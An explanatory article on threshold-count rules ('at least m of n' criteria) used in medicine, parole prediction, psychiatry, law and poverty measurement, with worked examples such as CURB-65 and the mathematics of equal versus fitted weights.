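# Threshold-count rules as decision aids in medicine and public policy

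## What a threshold-count rule is

A threshold-count rule is a short list of yes/no conditions and a number. The user counts the conditions that hold and acts if the count reaches the number. An example is "treat as high risk if at least three of these five conditions hold". Doctors use such rules to decide which patients need a hospital bed. Courts, police forces and welfare agencies use them too, or use similar scores that give some conditions more points than others. The rules' main appeal is that they fit on a card and need no computer. People argue about how many cases a simple count gets wrong that an elaborate statistical model would get right, and about whether the doctors and officials who use a count understand it as well as they think they do.

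### CURB-65, scored by hand

CURB-65 dates from 2003, and hospital doctors use it to judge how dangerous a case of pneumonia is. It has five criteria, a *criterion* being any condition that a person either meets or does not. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, gives one point for each of these in its current guideline (September 2025):

- Confusion: a score of 8 or less on the abbreviated Mental Test, or new disorientation in person, place or time
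- Urea in the blood above 7 mmol per litre
- Respiratory rate of 30 breaths a minute or more
- Blood pressure that is low: a lower (diastolic) figure of 60 or less, or an upper (systolic) figure under 90
- Age of 65 or more

Most items in a threshold-count rule begin as measurements. A *cut point* is the value at which a measurement turns into a yes or a no: 65 for age, 30 for breaths per minute. For confusion, it can be a score on the ten-question abbreviated Mental Test, where a patient with eight or fewer right answers counts as confused. Cut points make a rule quick to apply, but they discard information. A patient who breathes 29 times a minute gets the same zero as one who breathes 14 times, and a patient of 95 gets the same single point as one of 65.

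A hypothetical 71-year-old woman arrives at hospital with pneumonia. She knows who and where she is (0 points). Her urea is 9.2 (1 point). She takes 24 breaths a minute (0). Her blood pressure is 118 over 58, and although the upper figure is healthy, the lower one is 60 or below (1). She is over 65 (1). Her total score is 3.

The risk that goes with a score of 3 has to be found by counting deaths among patients who scored 3. Grudzinska, Aldridge and colleagues (2019), in *Early identification of severe community-acquired pneumonia*, reviewed the records of adults who came to a large Birmingham hospital with pneumonia between October 2014 and January 2016. They could calculate a CURB-65 score for 1,311 of them. For most of the others, staff had not recorded whether the patient was confused. The table shows the death rates of the scored patients alongside the risk bands and places of care in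 the English guideline.

| Score | Birmingham patients | Died within 30 days | Risk band, NICE | Place of care to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 173 | 3.5% | low (under 3%) | home, with follow-up in primary care |
| 1 | 287 | 11.5% | low (under 3%) | home, with follow-up in primary care |
| 2 | 395 | 18.5% | intermediate (3% to 15%) | virtual ward, same-day emergency care, hospital at home, or a hospital bed |
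| 3 | 309 | 26.9% | high (over 15%) | hospital bed, with critical care if appropriate |
| 4 | 129 | 45.0% | high (over 15%) | hospital bed, with critical care if appropriate |
| 5 | 18 | 38.9% | high (over 15%) | hospital bed, with critical care if appropriate |

The dip from 4 to 5 is based on 18 patients and probably means nothing. The woman's score of 3 puts her in the high band, so her doctor should consider admitting her to hospital. If the nurse had read her lower blood pressure number as 61, her score would have been 2, and the options would have included a virtual ward, where hospital staff monitor patients at home.

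NICE asks doctors to use the score together with clinical judgement, because other illnesses or a pregnancy can make it misleading. A visual summary of the guideline, NICE's *Community-acquired pneumonia (adults presenting to hospital)*, includes a warning that score and severity may not match. In practice, English doctors apply a count that they can override. General practitioners, who seldom have a urea result, count only the other four criteria. The woman scores 2 on that version, which is enough for a GP to consider sending her to hospital.

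### The general formula

Let xᵢ be 1 if criterion i holds and 0 if it does not, and let wᵢ be the points that criterion i carries. The answer is yes if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t

and no otherwise. The number t is the *count threshold*. In a threshold-count rule every w is 1, so the sum is just the number of criteria that hold, and t is the m in "at least m of n". For the woman the sum is 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3, and with t = 3 the answer is yes. In a *point score* the weights are whole numbers that may differ from one criterion to the next.

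Threshold-count rules go by several names. Zhang, Ustun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists*, call them checklists or M-of-N rules, and point out that a low threshold is slightly more convenient because the user can stop checking as soon as M criteria hold. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, reverse the letters and write "N-of-M".

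NEWS is a point score that English hospitals use as an early warning for patients with any illness. As Grudzinska and colleagues describe it, staff give points for alertness, breathing rate, blood pressure, heart rate, oxygen level and temperature, with more points for more abnormal readings. A total of 5, or a 3 on any single measurement, triggers an urgent review, so the rule is not purely a sum. The sepsis score qSOFA is a pure count again, with a threshold of two out of three criteria: altered mental state, 22 or more breaths a minute, and an upper blood pressure of 100 or less. The woman with pneumonia meets only the breathing criterion, so she is below the threshold on qSOFA, although she is high risk on CURB-65. Part of the difference comes from the cut points, because her 24 breaths a minute earn a point on qSOFA but not on CURB-65.

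Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues prefer unit weights because a doctor in a hurry is more likely to make a mistake when adding weights such as +5 and −3. Equal weights also lose less accuracy than one might expect, at least when every criterion points the same way. But a count can act like a weighted point score even when every weight is 1. One of their checklists, for predicting death in people with cystic fibrosis, has four criteria and a threshold of 2. Three of the four concern FEV₁, the volume of air a person can force out in one second, as a percentage of what doctors would expect. A patient gets one point for a fall of at least 15% from the best result of the past five years, one for a current result of 50% or below, and one more for 30% or below. A patient at 28% therefore gets two points for current FEV₁ alone and counts as high risk whatever the other two criteria show.

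At the extremes, a threshold-count rule becomes an "any of" rule (m = 1), where one criterion is enough, or an "all of" rule (m = n), where every criterion must hold. Among the 1,311 Birmingham patients, an "any of" version of CURB-65 would flag 1,138, including 254 of the 260 who died. An "all of" version would flag 18, of whom 7 died.

### What counting saves

Logicians have a standard way to write any rule over yes/no conditions, *disjunctive normal form* (DNF): a list of alternatives with "or" between them, each alternative a set of conditions with "and" between them. Here is "at least three of five" in that form, with C for confusion, U for urea, R for respiratory rate, B for blood pressure and A for age:

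(C and U and R) or (C and U and B) or (C and U and A) or (C and R and B) or (C and R and A) or (C and B and A) or (U and R and B) or (U and R and A) or (U and B and A) or (R and B and A)

That list has ten alternatives and mentions criteria thirty times, whereas the count needs only the five criteria and the number 3. The woman satisfies exactly one alternative, (U and B and A), and a reader has to search the list to find it. In general, the list has n!/(m!(n−m)!) alternatives, a number that grows quickly. Under the NICE guideline, doctors also should not routinely send a pneumonia patient home if two or more of seven findings were present in the past 24 hours. Written this way, that rule would need 21 pairs, and a 5-of-10 rule would need 252 alternatives.

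A flowchart does no better. *BOOLXLLM* (Cheng, Kadıoğlu and Wang, 2026) reports that a decision tree, which asks about one criterion at a time and branches on the answer, needs 19 questions in total to reproduce "at least three of five". Such a tree can stop once three criteria have held or three have failed. Each of these two outcomes can be reached in one way after three questions, three ways after four and six ways after five, so the tree has 20 endings. A tree of yes/no questions always has one fewer question than it has endings, which gives 19.

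A threshold-count rule is shorter than a rule in disjunctive normal form (DNF) only when the true pattern is roughly a count. Suppose the dangerous patients were those with both confusion (C) and high urea (U), or both fast breathing (R) and low blood pressure (B). In DNF this is one short line, (C and U) or (R and B), but no point score can express it, whatever its weights. If t is the score's threshold, the weights of C and U must add up to at least t, and so must those of R and B, so the four weights total at least 2t. But the weights of C and R must add up to less than t, and so must those of U and B, so the same four weights total less than 2t, which is a contradiction.

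### Measuring accuracy

Eight made-up patients are enough to define the usual measures. Their predicted risks come from an imaginary table like those that accompany many scores.

| Patient | Score | Predicted risk of death | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 60% | died |
| 2 | 3 | 40% | died |
| 3 | 2 | 20% | died |
| 4 | 3 | 40% | survived |
| 5 | 2 | 20% | survived |
| 6 | 1 | 10% | survived |
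| 7 | 1 | 10% | survived |
| 8 | 0 | 5% | survived |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a rule flags. With a threshold of 3, the rule flags patients 1, 2 and 4, including two of the three deaths (67%). *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that the rule does not flag, here four of the five survivors (80%). Lowering the threshold to 2 raises sensitivity to 100% but reduces specificity to 60%. CURB-65 showed the same trade-off among real patients in Birmingham. With a threshold of 2, its sensitivity was 85% and its specificity 40%, and it missed 39 of the 260 deaths. With a threshold of 3, the figures were 57% and about 70%, and it missed 112. The best threshold depends on how bad a missed death is compared with an unnecessary hospital stay, which accuracy statistics don't measure.

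The *AUC* (area under the curve) summarizes a score's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The patients in the table form 15 pairs of one death and one survivor. The patient who died has the higher score in 12 pairs, the survivor does in 1, and 2 are ties, so the AUC is (12 + 1)/15, or 0.87. Grudzinska and colleagues found AUCs of 0.69 for CURB-65, 0.63 for NEWS and 0.62 for qSOFA.

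AUC depends only on the order of the scores. *Calibration* is agreement between the predicted risks and the observed death rates. The risks in the table add up to 2.05 expected deaths, and three people died, so this imaginary score predicts too few, though with eight patients that could easily be luck. Dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the AUC at 0.87 but lower the expected deaths to about 0.2. A score can therefore rank patients well and still give percentages that would badly mislead a doctor who took them literally.

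A real example comes from a Birmingham hospital, where 39 of the 460 patients with CURB-65 scores of 0 or 1 died, or 8.5%. NICE puts the risk of death at those scores at under 3%. The Birmingham study was an *external validation*, a test of a rule on people from a different place or time than those it was built on. The score's designers had worked with 1,068 patients from Britain, New Zealand and the Netherlands, of whom 9% died within 30 days. In Birmingham 19% did. The Birmingham patients were older, and they included nursing-home residents and others whom the designers had left out. These differences explain only some of the gap, because the death rate at scores of 0 and 1 is still 7.9% without the patients from long-term care or on regular intravenous treatment or dialysis. Selection probably also plays a part. The hospital was already using CURB-65, so its doctors had a reason to send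 low scorers home, and the ones they kept may have looked ill in ways that the five criteria miss.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

People who recommend threshold-count rules usually call them interpretable, a word that can mean at least three things. It can mean that a person can carry out the rule by hand, as with the woman's 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1. It can also mean that a person can tell what would change the answer. Losing any one of her three points would take the woman out of the high band, while faster breathing would raise her score to 4 without changing her band. If she had started at 4, no single improvement would have moved her out of the high band. Someone can add up scores correctly for years without working this out. Finally, the word can mean only that the rule feels clear to the person using it.

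Researchers measure these separately. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people explanations of an AI system that graded wines or sorted mushrooms, some as decision trees and some as lists of weights. Participants had to predict the system's answer (*forward simulation*) and change one attribute so that the answer would flip (*counterfactual simulation*). They did worse at the second task. The gap may depend on the type of model. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that people using decision trees were right about 77% of the time on both kinds of task, while people using neural networks were right 60% of the time on the plain calculation and 54% on the "what if" question.

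People's sense of how well they understand can also differ from how well they perform. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people learn to predict a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted stretches of a curve, then asked them how well they had understood. Participants' ratings correlated with their performance only in the group whose highlights were fully correct. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had been using.

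## The historical record: where the rules came from

### Parole in Illinois

In the early 1920s Sam Warner, a professor studying the Massachusetts Reformatory, searched 680 of its files for differences between men who kept the terms of their parole and men who broke them. He compared about sixty items of information, found small differences or none, and concluded that the parole board had little to base its decisions on. The sociologist Hornell Hart objected within months. None of Warner's 300 successful parolees had reported that his mother had ever been arrested or jailed, while 4% of the violators had, and Hart argued that this gap could not be chance. Because the gap was too small to decide any one man's case, Hart proposed combining many such differences into a total score for each man. A board could then look up how often men with the same total had broken parole in the past.

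Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, names Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, as the first to do this. For a 1928 report on parole in Illinois, Burgess examined the files of 3,000 men, 1,000 from each of three institutions. He sorted them on 21 factors, including offence, criminal record, work record, age and punishments in prison. A man earned one point for each factor on which he belonged to a group that had violated parole less often than the average for his institution. At Joliet prison, where the average violation rate was 28.4%, men with a record of regular work (12.2%) or irregular work (24.3%) got the point, while men with only casual work (30.3%) or no work record (44.4%) did not. Burgess therefore used data to decide which answers counted in a man's favour, but he gave a factor that halved the risk the same single point as one that barely changed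 it.

The best-known results cover only the 1,000 men from Joliet.

| Points | Men | Men who broke parole | Share who broke parole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 3 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 16 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 25 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 30 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 126 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 57 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 19 | 76.0% |

The range from 1.5% to 76% made the table famous, and the psychologist Paul Meehl later used it in his comparison of statistical and clinical prediction. The table is less impressive for sorting men into two groups. Someone who predicted that all 1,000 would keep parole would be wrong about the 285 who didn't. Someone who used the table would predict failure only for the 110 men with six points or fewer, since those were the only groups in which most men failed, and would be wrong 243 times, about 15% less often.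 *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reviews 22 published tables and reports that they cut errors by 16% on average. Most parolees had scores at which the risk was close to the average, so knowing the score seldom changed the best guess.

Illinois began using parole prediction tables in 1933, without a count threshold. A sociologist told the parole board how often men in the prisoner's score group had violated parole, and the board decided whether to grant parole. Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, warned against using the figure "too mechanically", since the board also had a psychiatrist's report, information about the prisoner's job prospects and a hearing with him.

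The tables soon began to overestimate failures. At one institution Burgess found 40% fewer failures than the table predicted, and still 18.8% fewer after he allowed for the board's preference for low-risk men. He took this as good news about the board, the parole officers and the justice system generally. He may have been right, but the predicted failure rates given to the board were too high. Schuessler describes two later checks of a 1938 Illinois table. In both, men violated parole less often than the table predicted. Lloyd Ohlin, who ran the larger check, on 8,013 parolees, proposed updating the table every year from the records of men who had just finished their first year on parole.

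Two of Vold's criticisms of the 1928 study apply to many later scores. One is that it weighted every factor equally. Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck of Harvard had avoided this in their own tables by adding up the failure percentage for each group a man belonged to. Vold tried both methods on 1,192 men from Minnesota, and they ranked the men in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. The other criticism is that some factors depended on who filled in the form. Burgess had sorted prisoners into "social types" such as hobo, ne'er-do-well, gangster, drunkard, recent immigrant and farm boy, and one man could easily have been several of these. Vold doubted that anyone else could sort 1,000 men the same way. Ohlin later cut the list of factors to 12 and lost no accuracy.

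### Rheumatic fever

Rheumatic fever follows a throat infection with streptococcus bacteria and can permanently damage the heart valves. Doctors had no laboratory test for it in 1944, and they still have none. That year T. Duckett Jones, an American doctor, proposed dividing its signs into "major" and "minor". Two major signs, or one major and two minor, would make the diagnosis probable. Veasy (1995), in *Rheumatic fever*, writes that Jones mainly wanted reliable statistics on the disease, but also wanted to stop doctors from diagnosing it too often. Jones meant the criteria to serve only until someone found the cause or a specific test, according to *In Search of the Holy Grail*, a review of the search for that test.

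The signs came from bedside experience. Veasy found that Carey Coombs, an English doctor, had listed almost the same principal signs in a 1924 book: heart inflammation, joint inflammation, chorea (involuntary jerking movements) and lumps under the skin. According to *Jones criteria for diagnosis of acute rheumatic fever*, Jones's own list of major signs had joint pain instead of joint inflammation and added earlier attacks of the disease.

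The reasoning is clearest in the American Heart Association's *Jones Criteria (Modified) for Guidance in the Diagnosis of Rheumatic Fever*, published in 1955 and 1956. Jones helped prepare this revision before he died. The committee called the diagnosis "arbitrary and empirical" and gave no patient data for requiring two major signs, or one major and two minor. It classed a sign as major if it seldom occurred in the diseases doctors confused with rheumatic fever, regardless of severity. Chorea was major, while fever, which accompanies many illnesses, was minor. The committee left out rheumatic pneumonia, although it is dangerous, because it looks like heart failure and nearly always occurs in patients whose diagnosis is already obvious.

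The committee also avoided counting the same fact twice. Joint pain could not count as a minor sign if joint inflammation already counted as a major one. Three blood tests for inflammation together counted as at most one minor sign. The cystic fibrosis checklist described earlier has no such rule.

The major/minor rule can be written as a point score. For the 1956 version, which has six minor signs, each major sign can count for five points and each minor sign for one, with a threshold of seven. Two major signs score ten and one major with two minor scores seven, so both combinations meet the threshold. One major sign with one minor scores only six, as do all six minor signs without a major one.

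A strict rule suited the committee, which thought that in a doubtful case a false diagnosis could do even more harm than a missed one. Patients with the diagnosis faced long preventive treatment with sulfadiazine or antibiotics. Later revisions made the rule stricter. In 1956, evidence of a recent streptococcal infection was only one of the minor signs, but the 2015 version requires it in addition to the required number of signs, according to the MSD Manuals' *Modified Jones Criteria for a First Episode of Acute Rheumatic Fever (ARF)*. *In Search of the Holy Grail* attributes the tightening to the falling number of cases in the United States, and reports that doctors in places where the disease is still common sometimes missed patients as a result. Australia responded in 2006 by accepting additional major signs for high-risk groups, including inflammation of a single joint.

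Veasy thought the counting mattered less than it appeared to. A new heart-valve murmur of the right kind or typical chorea was enough for a diagnosis by itself, and the two skin signs almost never appeared alone. The count therefore mattered mainly for patients whose only major sign was joint inflammation, the most common and least specific sign of the disease.

### The Apgar score

Virginia Apgar, an anaesthetist at Columbia University in New York, published her point score for newborn babies in 1953. One minute after birth, someone in the delivery room gives 0, 1 or 2 each for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour, for a total between 0 and 10. Apgar (1953) opened *A Proposal for a New Method of Evaluation of the Newborn Infant* by complaining of the "unscientific observations" in writing about resuscitation.

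Apgar wanted to use the score to compare groups of babies, though hospitals now use it on individuals. She hoped to judge obstetric practices, kinds of pain relief for mothers, and methods of resuscitation by the newborns' condition. *The Apgar score has survived the test of time* (2005) describes how she considered several objective signs and kept five that delivery room staff could easily learn.

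Data that came in after Apgar had chosen the five signs showed that few babies scored 2 for colour at one minute, and many scored 0 although their other signs were excellent. Almost all of them could have scored 2 a few minutes later. Colour still stayed in the score, with the same maximum as heart rate. In 1958, Apgar and her colleagues reported on a larger test of more than 15,000 infants born over five years. *Evaluation of the Newborn Infant*, an account of that second report, credits the study with showing that the score predicted babies' health.

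### Counting symptoms in psychiatry

In the 1960s psychiatrists had no laboratory tests for their diagnoses, and they often diagnosed the same patient differently. Researchers therefore could not tell whether two studies of "depression" concerned the same illness. In 1972 John Feighner and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis published explicit criteria for 14 conditions. A definite diagnosis of depression required low mood for at least a month and at least five of eight other symptoms, and a "probable" diagnosis required four.

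The St. Louis psychiatrists had evidence for their categories, mainly from following patients over time and studying their families, but their thresholds lacked similar support. They had adapted their depression rule from a 1957 study by Walter Cassidy, who required six symptoms out of ten. According to a 2010 history of the criteria by Kenneth Kendler and two colleagues, Cassidy said he chose six because it sounded about right.

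In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association adopted the approach in DSM-III, the third edition of its diagnostic manual, and "at least m of n symptoms" became the standard form for many diagnoses. Its rule for depression required low mood or loss of interest, plus four of eight symptoms, for two weeks. The 1987 revision changed this to the rule American psychiatrists still use, which requires at least five of nine symptoms in the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause real distress or impairment, and the doctor must rule out other explanations such as drugs or a history of mania. Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, later told the writer James Davies that his colleagues chose five because four seemed too few and six too many.

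The number of ways to satisfy the rule is easy to work out. Nine symptoms that are each present or absent make 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Those with at least five present number

126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256,

counting the sets of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine. Some of these contain neither low mood nor loss of interest, so all their symptoms come from the other seven. There are 21 + 7 + 1 = 29 such sets, which leaves 227.

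Critics of the manual use this number to argue that depression is a loose collection of different conditions. One patient might have low mood, sleeplessness, tiredness, guilt and thoughts of suicide. Another might have loss of interest, a changed appetite, slowed movement, poor concentration and a tendency to sleep all day. Both have five of the nine symptoms and so receive the same diagnosis, but the only symptom they share is disturbed sleep, which one has as too little sleep and the other as too much.

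These two patients also show that no point score can reproduce the rule. They have ten symptoms between them, counting disturbed sleep twice. Suppose the same ten were divided differently, so that one patient had all seven symptoms other than low mood and loss of interest, and the other had low mood, loss of interest and disturbed sleep. Neither would qualify, because the first lacks a core symptom and the second has only three symptoms. Any point system gives both pairs the same combined total, which leads to the same contradiction as with the earlier rule that paired confusion with high urea and fast breathing with low blood pressure. A clinician has to check both the count and the core symptom, and can get either one wrong.

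Defenders of threshold counts usually reply to critics that a definition requiring every symptom would be useless in a clinic. If each of the nine symptoms appeared independently in 80% of people with the illness, only 13% of them would have all nine, but 98% would have at least five. Mark Zimmerman and colleagues (2015) found a similar pattern when they interviewed more than 1,500 people who met the criteria for depression. About 10% had all nine symptoms, so an "all of" rule would have excluded the other 90%. The patients met the criteria in 170 of the 227 possible ways, but nine of those combinations accounted for more than 40% of patients.

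The reply supports counting in general but gives little reason to choose five, since a threshold of four or six would also allow for missing symptoms. The critics' case is strongest for research and treatment, where a drug may help people with one pattern of symptoms but not those with another, and an average over everyone with the diagnosis would hide the difference.

### Counts in law and policy

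Lawmakers, by contrast, use counts because they want officials to treat like cases alike. They usually have no hidden illness or future event to predict.

Florida's felony score sheet gives points for the main offence, additional offences, injuries to victims and the defendant's record. *Perceptron Connectives in Knowledge Representation*, by Galliani, Righetti and colleagues, lists some of the values. Possession of cocaine is worth 16 points as the main offence and 2.4 otherwise, a moderate injury to a victim is worth 18, and failure to appear in court is worth 4. A defendant whose main offence is possession of cocaine, and who also moderately injured a victim and failed to appear in court, has 38 points. Three more counts of possession would raise the total to 45.2. Above 44 points, state law sets a minimum prison term, in months, of three-quarters of the points over 28, which is 12.9 months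 for this defendant. A judge can give less after finding a legally valid mitigating reason, although Galliani and colleagues call prison compulsory above the threshold.

The threshold fits the formula, which gives 12 months at exactly 44 points, because Florida's state prisons are for people with sentences longer than a year. The legislature set the points according to its judgement of how serious each offence is, and it can change them at any time.

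A smaller example from Galliani and colleagues shows how amending a score can go wrong. Students need three credits from four courses, where A and B are worth one credit each and C and D two each. The college then wants to make A compulsory. It can add a separate rule, or it can raise A to ten credits and the requirement to twelve. The same students pass either way. But if the college later adds a fifth course worth ten credits, a student can take that one and C and graduate without A, unless the college has used the separate rule.

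The European Union sorts companies by size with a two-of-three test, because small companies have lighter accounting duties. Under its Accounting Directive, with limits that the EU raised for inflation in 2023, a company is small if it stays within at least two of these:

- total assets of €5 million
- annual turnover of €10 million
- an average of 50 employees

A wholesaler with €14 million in turnover, €4 million in assets and 30 staff is therefore small. Wholesalers have high turnover for their size, so a turnover limit alone would have excluded this one. An "any of" test would be too generous, since a holding company with billions in assets may employ five people and would count as small. A company changes category only after two years in a row on the other side of the line, so one unusual year does not change its category. EU countries may set higher limits for small companies, up to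 €7.5 million in assets and €15 million in turnover.

The EU's data protection law requires an organization to assess the risks before it handles personal data in a way likely to put the people concerned at high risk. The law does not define "high risk" precisely, so in 2017 the national data protection authorities published guidelines with nine criteria. They include scoring or profiling people, monitoring them systematically, handling sensitive data, working on a large scale, and dealing with vulnerable people such as patients or children. In most cases, an organization that meets two of the nine should do an assessment. A hospital that stores its patients' genetic and health records meets at least three. An online magazine that emails the same daily digest to a long list of subscribers meets only the large-scale criterion.

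A rule that requires two of nine criteria is much looser than one that requires five. Of the 512 possible combinations, 502 meet the threshold of two, while 256 meet the threshold of five. The authorities could accept the looser rule because a needless assessment creates some paperwork, while a missing one may leave a dangerous system unexamined. They also left room for judgement, since an organization that meets only one criterion may still need an assessment, and one that meets two can decide against it if it records its reasons.

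Poverty researchers faced a similar choice between "any of" and "all of". A person may lack clean water, schooling or enough food without lacking the others. Counting people as poor if they lack any one of these can include most of a country, while requiring them to lack all of them includes almost nobody. The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster proposed a threshold in between. Their method sets a cutoff for each item, such as six years of schooling, and a threshold for how many items a person must lack to count as poor.

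The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published with Alkire's Oxford research group since 2010, uses the method with ten items. In whole numbers, the weights add up to 18 points. Poor nutrition, a child's death, too few years of schooling and a child out of school count three points each. Inadequate cooking fuel, sanitation, water, electricity and housing, and a lack of basic possessions, count one point each. A person is counted as poor if their household has six or more points, so two three-point items are enough, as are all six one-point items.

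Alkire and Foster also dealt with a weakness of every yes/no rule, that it ignores how far past the threshold someone is. They multiply the share of people who are poor by the average share of the maximum points that poor people have. Suppose three people in a group of ten are poor, with 6, 9 and 12 points. The share of poor people is 30%, their average score is 9 out of 18, and the index is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the person with 6 points becomes worse off and reaches 9, the share of poor people stays at 30%, but the index rises to about 0.17.

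Alkire and Foster acknowledge that the weights and the one-third threshold are value judgements. The published index therefore also includes figures for how many people are in severe poverty (at least half of the points) and how many are close to the line (between a fifth and a third).

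## Mathematical arguments for counting instead of weighting

Vold found that Burgess's one-point-per-factor method and a weighted one ranked parolees in much the same order, which can be explained mathematically. Under strict conditions, a count is the best possible rule. Under looser conditions, it is slightly worse than the best rule, but a researcher with only a few dozen cases may do even worse by estimating weights.

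### When a count is the best possible rule

Take a made-up disease that 10% of patients have, and three criteria for it.

| Criterion | Cases who meet it | Non-cases who meet it | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6 |
| B | 60% | 20% | 1.5 ÷ 0.25 = 6 |
| C | 40% | 10% | 0.667 ÷ 0.111 = 6 |

The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 90% gives odds of 9. A criterion's *odds ratio* is the odds of meeting it among cases divided by the odds among non-cases.

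Now suppose the criteria are independent within cases and within non-cases. Among people with the disease, those who meet A are no likelier than the others to meet B or C, and the same holds among people without it. Bayes's rule then lets a doctor start from the odds of disease before any examination, here 1/9, and multiply by one factor per criterion. For a criterion that the patient meets, the factor is the share of cases who meet it divided by the share of non-cases who do. For a criterion that the patient does not meet, it is the same ratio for not meeting it. For a patient who meets only A, the odds become

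1/9 × (0.9/0.6) × (0.4/0.8) × (0.6/0.9) = 1/18

and for a patient who meets only C,

1/9 × (0.1/0.4) × (0.4/0.8) × (0.4/0.1) = 1/18.

A patient who meets none of the three criteria has odds of 1/108 (a 0.9% risk). The odds are 1/18 (5.3%) with any one criterion, 1/3 (25%) with any two, and 2 (67%) with all three. Each extra criterion multiplies the odds by six, whichever it is. Statisticians call the count *sufficient* here, meaning that a doctor who knows it learns nothing more about the risk from hearing which criteria the patient met. A and C have equal weight even though most patients meet A and few meet C.

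Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into the addition that a point score needs:

log odds of disease = b + x₁ log R₁ + x₂ log R₂ + … + xₙ log Rₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 or 0 as before, Rᵢ is the odds ratio of criterion i, and b is the log odds for a patient who meets no criteria. The ideal weight of a criterion is therefore the logarithm of its odds ratio. If all the odds ratios are equal, the ideal weights are too, and a count does as well as any rule can.

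*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) describes a 1982 result by Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush about independent experts who answer a yes/no question. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the vote of an expert who is right with probability p should have a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). Equally reliable experts therefore get equal weights, and the best rule is a simple majority. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 covers this case, and *13 theorems in search of truth*, a survey of group decisions by Grofman, Owen and Feld, begins with the theorem. If five independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time.

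Medical criteria are rarely independent, because a severe infection can cause confusion, fast breathing and low blood pressure together. If two criteria always occur together, they provide only as much evidence as one but add two points to the count. The Jones committee guarded against this in 1956 by not counting joint pain when joint inflammation was already counted.

### Setting the threshold from the costs of errors

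Let M be the cost of missing a case and F the cost of a false alarm, in any common unit. For a patient whose risk is p, doing nothing costs pM on average and acting costs (1 − p)F. Acting is cheaper when

p/(1 − p) > F/M.

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, doctors should act when the risk exceeds 10%, which is odds of 1/9. In the example, the count threshold is then two. If the errors are equally bad, the risk must exceed 50% and the threshold is three. If a miss is 30 times as bad, a single criterion is enough.

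The same calculation can also be used to find the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms implied by a threshold. Suppose a committee knows that one criterion means odds of 1/18 and two mean odds of 1/3. If it chooses a threshold of two, it is treating a missed case as between 3 and 18 times as bad as a false alarm. If its members disagree with that range, they have chosen the wrong threshold.

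The threshold also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose the same three criteria, with the same odds ratios, are used in a clinic where only 1% of patients have the disease, and a missed case is still treated as nine times as bad as a false alarm. Patients who meet two criteria now have a 2.9% risk of disease, and those who meet all three have a 15.4% risk, so the threshold should rise to three. A rule that suits a hospital ward can therefore raise too many false alarms in a general practitioner's surgery, even if every criterion works equally well in both.

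### Why unequal weights often matter little

Real odds ratios are never exactly equal. Most research on how much accuracy a count loses when they differ concerns *linear models*, which multiply each measurement by a weight and add the results. Researchers *standardize* measurements in different units to make them comparable, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread.

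Take three standardized predictors that are uncorrelated with one another, and suppose that their true weights are 1, 2 and 3. The correlation between the plain sum and the ideally weighted sum is

(1 + 2 + 3) / √(3 × (1² + 2² + 3²)) = 6/√42 = 0.93.

If each pair of predictors has a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 12/√(6 × 25) = 0.98. Correlated predictors share some information, so an underweighted predictor still has some influence through the others. Accuracy falls in proportion, so if the ideal sum had a correlation of 0.60 with the outcome, the plain sum's correlation would be 0.56 with uncorrelated predictors and 0.59 with correlated ones.

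The statistician Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that with enough positively correlated predictors, almost any set of positive weights gives nearly the same result. In *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (1978), McClelland calculates that for two uncorrelated predictors, the unweighted sum correlates at 0.89 with the ideally weighted sum when one true weight is three times the other, and at 0.83 when it is five times. This correlation never drops below 0.71 unless the predictors are negatively correlated. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth derived a similar lower limit in 1975.

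The lowest possible correlation between the plain sum and the ideal one falls as the list of predictors gets longer. The worst case occurs when one predictor has all the true weight. With five predictors, the correlation is then only 0.45 if they are uncorrelated and 0.77 if each has a correlation of 0.5 with the others.

A count of yes/no criteria also differs slightly from a sum of standardized predictors. A criterion that half of patients meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that 5% meet has one of 0.22. A count therefore gives the rare criterion less than half the weight, relative to the common one, that standardizing would give it. Whether this is a fault depends on the criteria's odds ratios, because a count is ideal when they are equal.

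The psychologist Howard Wainer argued most strongly for equal weights, in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models: It Don't Make No Nevermind* (1976). He advised researchers to point every predictor in the right direction, discard any whose direction was unclear, standardize the rest and add them up. Einhorn and Hogarth had preferred fitted weights when a large sample showed that the true weights differed, but Wainer thought equal weights were good enough even for someone who knew the true ones.

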